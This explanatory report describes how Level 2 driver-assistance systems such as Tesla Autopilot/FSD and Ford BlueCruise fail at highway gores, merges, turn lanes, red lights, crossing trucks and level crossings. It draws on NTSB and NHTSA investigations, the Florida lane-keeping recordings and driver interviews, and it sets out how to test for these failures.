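# Failures of partially automated driving at complex road layouts, and how to find them before release

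## What partial automation does and what makes a road layout hard

Partial driving automation steers a passenger car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, calls this Level 2 on a six-level scale. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1 on its own, as is automatic steering within a lane, and a car that runs both together is at Level 2.

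The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigates suspected defects in vehicles and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates crashes and determines their probable causes. It makes recommendations to regulators and carmakers but cannot order a recall.

The driver of a Level 2 car must monitor the automation, keep track of the traffic, understand the system's limitations, and be ready to take full control at any moment, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Drivers may have no good way to learn those limitations. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), for example, the cruise control in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E did not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this design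 to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The NTSB found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the owner's manual did not specifically warn of this limitation.

NHTSA also considers the driver responsible for the system's traffic offences. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened an investigation of Tesla, states that at Level 2 the driver remains fully responsible for driving, including obeying traffic law.

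At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system prompts them to. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody needs to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* defines a Level 4 system as one that drives within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system as one that drives on all roads in all conditions.

A hands-free mode does not raise a car's SAE level. Ford's BlueCruise has one and is still Level 2, because the driver has to keep watching. Sales language obscures this distinction. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a new Mercedes-Benz system as "Level 2++", which is not a level on SAE's scale. The "++" indicates that the system does more, but not who is responsible.

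Every system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Systems differ in how strictly their software enforces that domain. Ford allows hands-free BlueCruise only on limited-access highways that have detailed maps and meet its criteria for lane width and curvature, while the hands-on mode has no restriction on road type. In 2018 Tesla told drivers that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings. The NTSB concluded that, unless Tesla built in limits, drivers would foreseeably keep using Autopilot outside its domain. A search for failures therefore has to cover both the roads the maker names and the usually larger set of roads on which the system will run.

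### From camera image to steering command

A Level 2 car repeats a short cycle of work many times a second. It begins with detection. Software searches each camera image for lane lines, kerbs and other road edges, and for vehicles, then converts their positions from pixels into metres on the road ahead. A common way to represent a lane line is as a curve,

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

where x is the distance ahead of the car and y the distance to one side. The number c₀ gives the line's sideways distance from the car now, c₁ the angle between the line and the car's heading, and c₂ how sharply the line bends. With one such curve for the left line and one for the right, the centre of the lane lies halfway between them.

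Next the software has to work out which lane leads where. Two parallel lanes can look identical for hundreds of metres before one leaves the highway. The clues are pavement arrows, overhead signs and the movements of other cars, and many of them come into view late.

A map helps here by showing how many lanes to expect and where they go, and the route shows which lanes the driver needs. But maps go out of date, so a system that uses both a map and a camera needs a rule for when they disagree. For speed limits, Ford uses the sign read by the camera when it differs from the map. A similar rule is needed for lane layouts, since the map may not match the markings at a newly repainted junction.

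Then the software chooses a path. This is simple for a system that only keeps its lane, because the path is the centre of the lane. Tesla's Autosteer in 2018 also used the car directly ahead as a guide, and it could shift the path to one side when a truck or guardrail was close. Finally, a controller compares the car's position and heading with the chosen path and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

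Systems that centre the car in a highway lane can use a simpler version of this cycle. BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane to start and to stay on, and the driver still makes most decisions about where to go. A system for city streets has to do much more. According to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, the company's city system changes lanes, merges into the correct lane, turns at junctions, and brakes and moves off at traffic lights along a whole navigation route.

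Makers also differ in how they build the software. In a modular design, one program detects lanes and objects (perception), another chooses the path (planning), and engineers define what passes between them. The alternative is to train a single neural network on recorded driving to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's driving software, draws this contrast in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British developer Wayve, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve set out in 2017 to replace separate perception, planning, mapping and control with one network.

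According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, an anonymous set of notes on a 2025 talk by Elluswamy, Tesla's network takes in 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, at 36 frames a second and 5 million pixels a frame. Divided into patches of five by five pixels, that is about 1.5 billion patches. The network also receives sound, the car's own motion and the route for the next few miles. It outputs the next steering command and the next acceleration.

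When a modular car takes the wrong lane, an engineer with its logs can check whether perception put the lane in the wrong place or planning picked the wrong one. A single network may not contain a separate record of the lane to check. Developers can train it to produce one alongside the steering command, but an accurate record does not prove that the steering depended on it. Elluswamy's slides list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of this approach. Outsiders rarely get logs from either kind of car, so they mostly have to judge by what the car did.

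### What is on sale in late 2026

Highway lane centring is the older product. Ford sells BlueCruise, a hands-free system, by subscription. The version the NTSB examined, on 2022 cars, combined separate cruise-control and lane-centring functions.

City systems are newer than highway systems, and there are fewer of them. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives on city streets as well as highways. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that about 2.9 million Teslas had it or its earlier test version. In January 2026 Tesla was the only carmaker with such a product in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes to Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (2026). Mercedes-Benz has sold its city system in China since late 2025. In the United States it is starting with an early-access programme in a few Californian cities in December 2026. Walford expects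 other American buyers to get city driving in 2027, after the hands-free highway functions. Mercedes-Benz itself gives the first half of 2027 as the date for both Germany and the United States.

BMW will introduce a Level 2 system for city and country roads in Germany in 2027, according to *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026). Rivian plans a wider release of its address-to-address system the same year. General Motors plans to go beyond Level 2 with an "eyes-off" system that will come first to the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026).

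American reports of Level 2 cars failing at city junctions concern Tesla largely because, until this month, American buyers could get a Level 2 system that handles those junctions from no other carmaker. The reports show what can go wrong, but not that Tesla's system is worse than its rivals, since there is almost nothing to compare it with.

The same product name can cover different systems. Mercedes-Benz developed its city system with Momenta for China and with Nvidia for Western markets, and it has announced Wayve as the partner for a further model. A good result on a Shanghai roundabout is therefore weak evidence of how the car sold in San Francisco will perform.

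### The vocabulary of road layouts

Road engineers have exact names for the places where these systems perform poorly. Several of the definitions below follow the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) manual that sets national standards for signs, signals and markings.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Diverge | A place where one stream of traffic splits into two, as at a highway exit |
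| Merge | A place where two streams join, as at an entrance ramp or where a lane ends |
| Gore area | The wedge of pavement between a through lane and a ramp that leaves or joins it; not for driving on |
| Lane drop | A through lane that turns into a compulsory exit lane or turn lane |
| Turn-only lane | A lane from which signs or arrows require a turn at the next junction |
| Signalled junction | A junction where traffic lights stop some streams so that conflicting ones can go |
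| T-junction | A junction where one road ends at the side of another |
| Roundabout | A circular junction where entering traffic gives way to traffic already going round |
| Level crossing | A place where a road and a railway cross at the same height; "grade crossing" in the United States |

Small differences between layouts can call for opposite actions. At a lane drop, the lane leads to the exit, so a driver who wants to stay on the highway must change lanes. At what FHWA calls a lane reduction, the lane narrows until it ends, and drivers in it must merge but stay on the highway. An option lane widens and then splits, so a car can reach either road without changing lanes. A turn bay is a new lane that opens beside the through lanes just before a junction. Drivers change lanes to enter it and turn, whereas at a lane drop they change lanes to stay on the road.

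### Where the lane is, where it leads, who may go first

A road layout is hard when it is difficult to tell where the lane is, where it leads, or who may go first. A system can get any one of these wrong while getting the other two right.

On a plain stretch of highway, two painted lines show where the lane is. At a diverge the lines move apart, and the gore area that opens between the lanes looks like another lane. Suppose, for example, that a ramp leaves to the right at about three degrees, so that its outer edge moves 1 metre sideways for every 20 metres of road, and the software mistakes that edge for the right-hand line of the through lane. The computed centre of the lane then drifts right by half a metre every 20 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it follows the computed centre at 30 metres per second (67 mph), it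 crosses the real line in just over a second.

The car may give no warning during that second. Autosteer displayed a message when it lacked adequate sensor data, but detecting a line in the wrong place would not necessarily trigger that message. Autopilot made this kind of error in Mountain View, California, in 2018, when it steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a gore area without alerting the driver. Junctions also make it hard to find the right lane, because lane lines often stop at the edge and the car has to cross open pavement to reach the correct lane on the far side.

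Even perfect detection of the lane lines does not establish where the lane leads. A car can be exactly centred in a turn-only lane and still go straight on. Several of the complaints and crash reports that NHTSA collected in 2025 describe Teslas running FSD doing this at junctions. The software may have missed the arrow, relied on an old map, or recognised the lane correctly and still chosen a path that the lane did not allow. These causes can look the same from outside, so an investigator without the car's logs should record the wrong movement and leave the cause open.

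Who may go first depends on rules as well as geometry. Under the FHWA manual, a round green light generally lets a driver turn left only after giving way to oncoming traffic, whereas a green arrow gives the turn its own protected time. Software that recognises only the colour can't tell which rule applies. At a T-junction without lights, right of way may depend on a single sign. Entering a roundabout requires judging which cars are already going round and which are about to leave. Some level crossings have lights and gates, but others have only signs and markings, so the software must detect the train itself.

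The most obvious error is to drive through a red light. NHTSA's 2025 file on Tesla includes crashes that began this way. In at least some of the reported incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. A simple failure to detect the light may not explain those cases, because a car that stops has responded to something at the junction.

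## Recognising failures at highway splits, ramps and merges

Partially automated cars fail at highway ramps in at least five ways. Several of these failures begin with the car moving sideways when it should not. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know which way the car moved, how sharply, how close it was to the split, and whether it gave a warning.

| Failure | Step that most likely goes wrong | What the driver sees |
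|---|---|---|
| Following the wrong line into a gore area | Detection: the software takes another line for the edge of the lane | The car steers smoothly into the space between the two roads, perhaps with no alert |
| Going straight where the lane curves | Control: the car does not turn the wheel far or fast enough | The car runs wide, towards the outside of the bend |
| Drifting into a lane that opens or closes | Detection or path choice: the computed lane becomes too wide or shifts | A slow drift to one side, sometimes with a late swerve at the split |
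| Taking an unwanted exit | Working out where the lane leads, or a wrong map | A tidy manoeuvre onto the wrong road |
| Misjudging a merge | Path choice: the software misjudges a gap or another car's movement | Late braking, or waiting beside a gap that is too small |

The middle column is a first guess. A car may also run wide because its camera never picked up the bend.

### The Mountain View crash

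The best-documented failure at a highway split killed a driver in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. According to the NTSB, the driver was heading south on US Highway 101 in a 2017 Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. The far-left lane ahead was an exit to State Route 85, and the Tesla was in the lane to its right, which stayed on US-101.

A gore area 630 feet (192 metres) long separated those two lanes. It widened to 17.5 feet (5.3 metres), more than the width of a traffic lane, and ended at a concrete barrier. A crash attenuator, a device that collapses gradually to slow a car down, stood in front of the barrier. The gore's left line, next to the exit lane, was easy to see, but its right line, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was faded along the first half of the gore. The pavement between the lines had no stripes.

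| Time before impact | Distance to attenuator | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 s | 938 ft (286 m) | 66 mph | Autopilot is following a car about 84 feet ahead |
| 5.9 s | 560 ft (171 m) | 64 mph | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees left |
| About 5 s | – | – | Autosteer loses the lane lines |
| 3.9 s | 375 ft (114 m) | 62 mph | The car is inside the gore, no longer detects a car ahead and begins to accelerate |
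| About 3.5 s | – | – | Autosteer picks up a strong line on its right |
| 0 s | 0 | 71 mph | The car hits the attenuator |

These figures come from the NTSB, except for the two entries on lane lines, which Wagman reported in *Tesla crash* (2020) from the agency's material. The line that Autosteer picked up at 3.5 seconds was the right-hand edge of the gore. The car was then roughly 340 feet from the attenuator, close to where the faded stretch ended. Autosteer was now using that edge line as the car's right boundary, when it should have been the left, and was centring the car in the gore as if it were a lane.

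The NTSB could not establish exactly why the car steered left. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. According to Wagman, the agency's staff thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the car ahead. The timings slightly support the stronger-line explanation, because the steering began almost a second before the reported loss of the lines, but the order is uncertain because "about five seconds" is only a rough figure.

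No system warned the driver. Tesla had designed its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking to detect vehicles, and neither responded to the attenuator. NHTSA's tests of such systems at the time used only vehicle-shaped targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. The cruise control made the impact worse by accelerating the car towards the 75 mph the driver had set once it no longer detected a car ahead.

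Autopilot had apparently done this before. The driver's family and a friend described repeated trouble at the same exit, and four days before the crash the driver texted the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two similar episodes in the car's records, on 27 February and 19 March. The records had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from the driver's routine. According to Wagman's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (2020), Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees left on 27 February and the driver steered back two seconds later. Autosteer made almost the same movement on the day of the crash. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel in both earlier episodes, but not in the last six seconds before the crash.

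The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver not responding. It attributed the lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a phone game. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. On this kind of road, Autosteer gave its first alert only after three minutes without detecting hands on the wheel.

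The road contributed mainly by making the crash more severe. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit the same attenuator at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage, and Caltrans, the state's transportation department, had not yet replaced the attenuator. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

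The NTSB did not include the road markings in the probable cause. Caltrans repainted the lines after the crash and added chevrons to the gore in July 2018. The NTSB found that the lack of chevrons had probably not contributed to the crash. Tesla had told the agency that striping the gore would not have changed how that version of the software behaved, although it might help later versions. The faded line is harder to rule out as a factor, since it was at the place where Autosteer went wrong. Tesla's instructions said not to use Autosteer where markings were faded, and the NTSB urged Tesla to build such limits into the software.

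Human drivers also had trouble with this gore. In the three years before the crash, vehicles hit the attenuator at least five times, once fatally. It had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the Caltrans district. Repair records like these are an easy way to choose places for testing, although they do not show why each driver hit the barrier.

This crash is good evidence of how following lane lines can fail, but Tesla has since redesigned the system, so the crash is weak evidence of what a Tesla would do at the same exit in 2026. An update meant to improve the recognition of faded lines was available before the crash. Tesla tried 13 times in the preceding nine days to send it to this car, but the connection failed each time. In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines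 or finds neither a lane nor a car ahead. It also added a warning and hard braking for some unidentified objects. The NTSB did not know whether these changes would have prevented the crash. Tesla's current network has another design, which turns video directly into steering commands.

### Ramps and curves in other makers' cars

The broadest public data on other makers come from *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), which has 389 hours of recordings, mostly from Florida, covering 62 car models. Most of the hours come from 19 models that the team rented at Tampa's airport, including Hondas, Toyotas, Fords, Kias, Hyundais and Teslas. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and read the car's internal data, which showed whether lane centring was on. Openpilot, an open-source driving system, estimated the position of the lane lines from the video but did not control the car.

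Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, searched these recordings for failures. They counted an offset of more than 0.25 metres from the lane centre as a significant deviation, and an offset of more than 0.65 metres, or any case in which lane centring switched off, as a critical failure. On flat, gently curving roads with clear markings and good visibility, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre.

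Performance was less consistent at ramps and merges, where lane lines often disappear. Some cars kept to the correct position, while others lost the line or mistook another line for it. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 passing a merge moved 0.4 metres to the left when the right-hand side of its lane changed, and its lane centring then switched off. Wang and colleagues class this as a planning error because the car's lane detection was clear. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the centre of its lane as it passed a diverge. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows the left line where the markings on the right change.

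Following the left lane line would work well at an ordinary right-hand exit. At a left exit like the one in Mountain View, the right line stays with the highway, so a fixed preference for the left line could lead the car off the highway. Tests at right-hand exits alone would not reveal this failure.

The comparison does not show that the Ford is the better car, because the two cars were on different stretches of road. The researchers also could not decode the Ford's lane-detection signal, so their explanation is a guess based on how the car moved. Openpilot is least reliable as a reference at ramps, because it too has to estimate where the lane is when a line disappears.

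The recordings also show an Ioniq 5 running 1.2 metres wide to the right on a sharp left-hand bend, enough to cross the line of a 3.6-metre lane. Wang and colleagues attribute this to control, and think that limits on steering force, or on how fast the wheel may turn, kept the car from turning sharply enough. Makers set such limits for safety. A lawsuit over a Cybertruck crash in Houston concerns an alleged failure that looks similar from outside.

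The average drift on curves was much smaller. Wang and colleagues fitted the equation

d = 0.214 − 8.327κ

where d is the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres and κ is the curvature of the road, or one divided by its radius in metres. The minus sign means that the car drifts towards the outside of the bend. A tight ramp with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02, which shifts the car by only 17 centimetres. An average like this hides the few bends on which the steering reaches its limit, so a tester should look at the largest deviations as well. Skilled human drivers in the same data moved slightly towards the inside as they entered a bend, which left them more room for error.

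### How road markings affect the camera

A camera detects a painted line largely by its contrast with the pavement. Worn paint has less contrast, as does white paint on pale concrete. Glare can wash the line out, and snow or spray can cover it. The best lane-detection programs score above 97% on TuSimple, a standard set of test images, but real roads often combine several of these problems.

In the Florida data, faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the factors most strongly associated with failure, and some combinations made failure much more likely. In one recording, a car on white pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on that side, and the driver had to take over. Wang and colleagues compared the failures with a similar amount of normal driving. This method can identify conditions that are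 unusually common among failures, but it can't measure how likely a car is to fail on a particular faded road.

Lane markings may be more dangerous when one line is bright and the other is worn than when both are worn. A system that loses both lines may alert the driver, but one that follows the wrong line because it is brighter may not detect a problem. The markings in Mountain View were uneven in this way. Tests should therefore vary the condition of the left and right lines separately.

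### What Tesla drivers describe

Crash investigations and recordings cover few of the times a driver corrects the car and carries on. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 Tesla users in online interviews when they switched off Autopilot or FSD Beta, the earlier test version of FSD, and when the systems switched themselves off. The users were recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and one researcher sorted their answers into categories.

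One category, "discontinuities in road design", covers on-ramps, off-ramps and lanes that merge or split. One driver's car moved into a left-turn lane for no apparent reason when the lane opened up. Another driver said the system switched itself off near off-ramps. A third driver's car took a freeway exit it should have passed, and the driver did not use the system again on that trip.

The clearest account of drifting into a new lane appears under a different heading, "non-standard roads". One driver said that where no dotted line separates a new exit lane from the through lane, the car treats the two as one very wide lane, moves to the middle of it, and makes a sudden decision where they separate. This is dangerous because the middle leads straight to the tip of the gore and, if each lane is 3.6 metres wide, is 1.8 metres from the centre of either lane.

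Nordhoff and De Winter suggest that a mismatch between map and navigation data may explain why cars took wrong routes. One driver always switched Autopilot off at a particular freeway corner because the map was wrong there. If mismatched data is the cause, repainting the lane markings would not prevent wrong exits, and the same car would probably repeat the error at the same place until someone corrected the data.

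The interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Nordhoff and De Winter reported a category if at least five people mentioned it, and they did not record how many ramps each driver had passed without trouble. The sample was 91% male and 30% engineers, and came from online groups whose members may use the system more, or watch it more closely, than other owners. The researchers had no vehicle data to verify the accounts. Some drivers took over before the car had made a mistake, so nobody knows what it would have done. The interviews are more useful as a list of situations to test.

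### Merging with other cars

At a merge, the software also has to predict what other drivers will do. One of the Tesla users described a car that tried to change lanes on the freeway without enough space, then stayed where it was with its indicator on, holding up or confusing the drivers behind.

The reverse problem arises when another car moves in ahead. In *Active Driving Assistance* (2025), the American motoring association AAA summarises its tests of five cars in heavy traffic. The most common problem was a poor response to a car cutting in. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports 199 such events, or one every 8.6 miles (14 km), and drivers had to intervene in 179 of them. Poor lane centring came second, at one event every 11.3 miles (18 km). These totals do not separate ramps from ordinary lanes, and heavy traffic is a different test from a merge at full highway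 speed. They do show that makers other than Tesla have trouble with cars entering the lane, since the five cars included both hands-on and hands-off designs and could not all have used a single maker's system.

Some systems switch off partway through the manoeuvre, as the Ioniq 5's did. The driver then has to steer immediately, but may not realise it. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) recommends more obvious alerts when a system deactivates. An investigator should note when lane centring switched off and when the driver noticed, because the car may have left its lane between those two moments, with nobody steering.

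## Recognising failures at junctions, turn lanes and crossings

At a junction, a partially automated car can stay between its lane lines and still do something dangerous. Most of these failures fit one of five descriptions: the car disobeyed a signal or stop sign, made a movement its lane did not allow, drove on the wrong side of the road, failed to respond to traffic crossing its path, or drove onto a level crossing as a train approached. Dashcam footage or a witness account can usually show which of these happened, but not why.

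### What drivers and Tesla reported to NHTSA

The best official record of the first three errors is the document that opened NHTSA's investigation PE25012 into Tesla's FSD in October 2025. It draws on owner complaints, media reports and the reports that manufacturers must file on crashes involving driving automation.

| What the car allegedly did | Owner complaints | Media reports | Mandatory crash reports |
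|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed a red light, or displayed the wrong signal to the driver | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entered an opposing lane, or tried to turn into a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The rows overlap because some owners described more than one error. The last column adds up to 12, but NHTSA lists only 11 crash reports by number, so at least one crash report appears in more than one row. The agency had 44 complaints, but the first column adds up to 42, so at least two complaints must concern something else.

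These are allegations, and NHTSA opened the investigation to assess them. The 58 incidents on file included 14 crashes and 23 reported injuries, but no deaths. By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), its letter of detailed questions to Tesla.

There were four crash reports and six complaints about movements from the wrong lane, compared with two crash reports and 18 complaints about driving on the wrong side. This does not show that lane errors are more likely to end in a crash, because owners choose whether to complain, and a swerve towards oncoming traffic is more frightening than an illegal but harmless movement from a turn lane. The numbers are also very small for a fleet of 2.9 million cars.

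### Red lights and stop signs

According to the red-light complaints, some cars set off before the light changed, some did not stop fully, and some showed the driver the wrong signal on the screen. The explanations that follow are inferences from how such systems work, because NHTSA had not established a cause when it opened the investigation.

A screen that shows green when the light is red suggests a perception error. The software may also miss the light. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses a traffic-light detector that mostly made errors by missing lights and seldom confused red with green. It missed lights far more often at long range, and it missed one red light when a lorry passed in front. If the software has the expected position of a light, it can treat a missing one as red. But if that position comes from a map, the safeguard will not work at a junction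 where the lights are newer than the map.

If the screen shows a red light but the car goes anyway, the software may have applied the wrong light to its lane. For example, when the left-turn lane has a red arrow and the through lanes have a green light, the software can read both colours correctly but follow the wrong one. Some cars reportedly stopped and then set off on red, possibly because a signal for another lane changed while they waited. A planning error could look the same, as could a network that uses different information for the screen display and the steering.

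Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction, such as its signal positions or map data, contributed to the errors.

Stop signs are simpler than traffic lights because they have only one meaning, but a car can miss them too. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 did this in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, which could mean either FSD or Autopilot. An investigator would need to know which, because FSD is supposed to stop at signs, while Autopilot's basic steering and cruise control are not. In 2019, a Tesla passed a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while on Autopilot, which was not designed to stop for it.

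### Turn-only lanes and the wrong side of the road

A partially automated car, like a human driver, can go straight on from a turn-only lane. It may have missed the arrow because the paint was worn or queuing traffic covered it. It may also be using an old map, or have planned badly, for example by failing to change lanes in time and continuing along its route anyway.

Repeated runs can help separate these causes. If the car moves into the correct lane when the road is empty but not in heavy traffic, it probably has the right information about the lanes but has trouble changing between them. If it goes straight from the turn-only lane even on an empty road, the cause is more likely a missed arrow or an outdated map. Tesla recalled an earlier version of FSD in 2023 partly because it could go straight from a turn-only lane.

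Driving on the wrong side covers three situations in NHTSA's file. Some cars entered opposing lanes during or just after a turn, some crossed a double yellow line while going straight, and some tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs.

In the United States, a car turning left from a side road onto a divided highway has to cross the nearer carriageway and join the farther one. The middle of the junction has few painted lines to follow, and a car that turns a little too early ends up in the nearer carriageway, facing oncoming traffic. The software may have misidentified that carriageway as the correct one, or it may have identified the correct one and cut the corner.

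When a car crosses a plainly visible double yellow line, the way it moves helps identify the cause, since missing lines cannot explain the error. A slow drift suggests a problem with line detection or steering. A definite lane change, especially with the indicator on, suggests that the software planned to use the other lane, perhaps to pass an obstacle or because it had misidentified the lane's direction. Some of the reported incidents looked like definite lane changes, with little notice to the driver.

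Owners also complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driver displays, calls this type of error a silent failure. The system never prompts the driver to take over because its picture of the road, or its plan, does not match the real hazard. If the software has classified a red light as green, for example, it detects no problem that would trigger an alert. The absence of a warning therefore does little to show which step failed.

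The car's logs could provide much more information. NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla to submit, by 17 April 2026, a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and which movement and lane the software planned to use. Wrong perception, a map conflict, and a bad plan based on good information would each leave a different record.

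### Trucks crossing the highway

In three fatal crashes, Teslas on Autopilot hit trucks that were crossing or turning on a highway. The car had the right of way in the first two, and police cited the truck driver in the third. The failure was that neither the car nor its driver responded in time to the truck driver's mistake.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the first crash, near Williston, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) covers the second, in Delray Beach, Florida. The sources for the third, near Warrenton, Virginia, are NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the television station KVIA, and CDLLife's *Feds to investigate deadly Tesla vs. big rig crash* (2023).

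| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Warrenton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | US-27A, four lanes with a median | US 441, four lanes with a median | US 29, four lanes with a median |
| Truck's movement | Turning left from the opposite direction into a side road | Leaving a farm driveway to cross and turn left | Turning out of a truck stop |
| Tesla's speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) | 70 mph (45) |
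| Driver's response | None | None | Some action in the last second |

All three roads look like a motorway to the driver. They have several lanes, clear markings, high speeds and a central median, but vehicles can enter from the side. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways and 17 median openings along 5 miles (8 km) of US 441 around the Delray Beach crash. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day.

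Tesla meant Autosteer for limited-access highways, but in 2016 the software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the car cruise at up to 90 mph. The NTSB found that the software classed another road on the same trip as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and held the car to 5 mph over the limit there. A divider separates the car from oncoming traffic, but trucks can still cross through any openings in the median.

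A system built for motorways mainly has to follow vehicles moving in the same direction, so crossing traffic is hard for it in at least three ways.

The first difficulty is the shape of a trailer, which the camera has to recognise from the side, where it is long and high with a gap underneath. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual shapes could make its emergency braking system slow to classify a vehicle as a threat, or prevent it from doing so. In Delray Beach, the camera software did not track the truck consistently, and its detections never matched the radar's, as emergency braking required them to.

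The second is motion. Radar readily measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but a truck driving straight across the road does neither by its own movement. The radar can therefore confuse it with a stationary object such as a bridge or a sign, which cruise control often ignores. This is a general weakness of automotive radar, and the NTSB did not identify it as the cause of these crashes.

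The third difficulty is the short time available to react. The truck in Delray Beach was crossing at about 11 mph (4.9 metres per second), and the Tesla hit it roughly 13 metres behind its front bumper. At a steady speed, the front of the truck would have entered the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the Tesla was 80 metres away. Stopping from 69 mph takes about 59 metres under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), which leaves 0.7 seconds to detect the truck and apply the brakes. A system that responds only to vehicles already in its lane has almost no margin, so it needs to detect that a truck at the side of the road is not stopping.

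The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the Delray Beach truck in time to take evasive action, and NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about the Warrenton crash. In Williston, the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA also examined 109 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit something in its path, and found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. Those crashes involved many kinds of obstacle, not just crossing trucks.

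Driver monitoring did not help in Delray Beach. The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the crash, and at that speed the car would not have shown its first hands-off warning for about 25 seconds. For both Florida crashes, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, and in Delray Beach it added Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable roads. Tesla argued that such restrictions do not apply at Level 2, where "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

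Other makers' cars had the same weakness at the time of the Williston crash. NHTSA tested a 2015 Mercedes-Benz C300 alongside a Tesla Model S on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing straight ahead or turning left across its path. According to the NTSB, NHTSA also surveyed a dozen makers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for crossing traffic. NHTSA therefore concluded that the Tesla's system had worked as designed and found no defect.

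These crashes remain a good guide to which roads to test, particularly for highway systems that drivers can switch on outside their operational design domain. They are weaker evidence about city systems such as FSD, which are designed to handle cross-traffic.

### Level crossings

Most of the public evidence on level crossings concerns Tesla and comes from drivers' accounts and videos. Much of it originated in one NBC News investigation in September 2025. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that six drivers told NBC about problems with FSD at crossings, that four of them supplied videos, and that NBC found seven more videos online. A letter from two senators urging NHTSA to investigate, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), relied largely on the same reporting, so the three sources should not count as independent evidence.

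NHTSA had already raised the problem with Tesla. Eight days after the senators' letter, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, that included level crossings, but it gave no count of incidents there.

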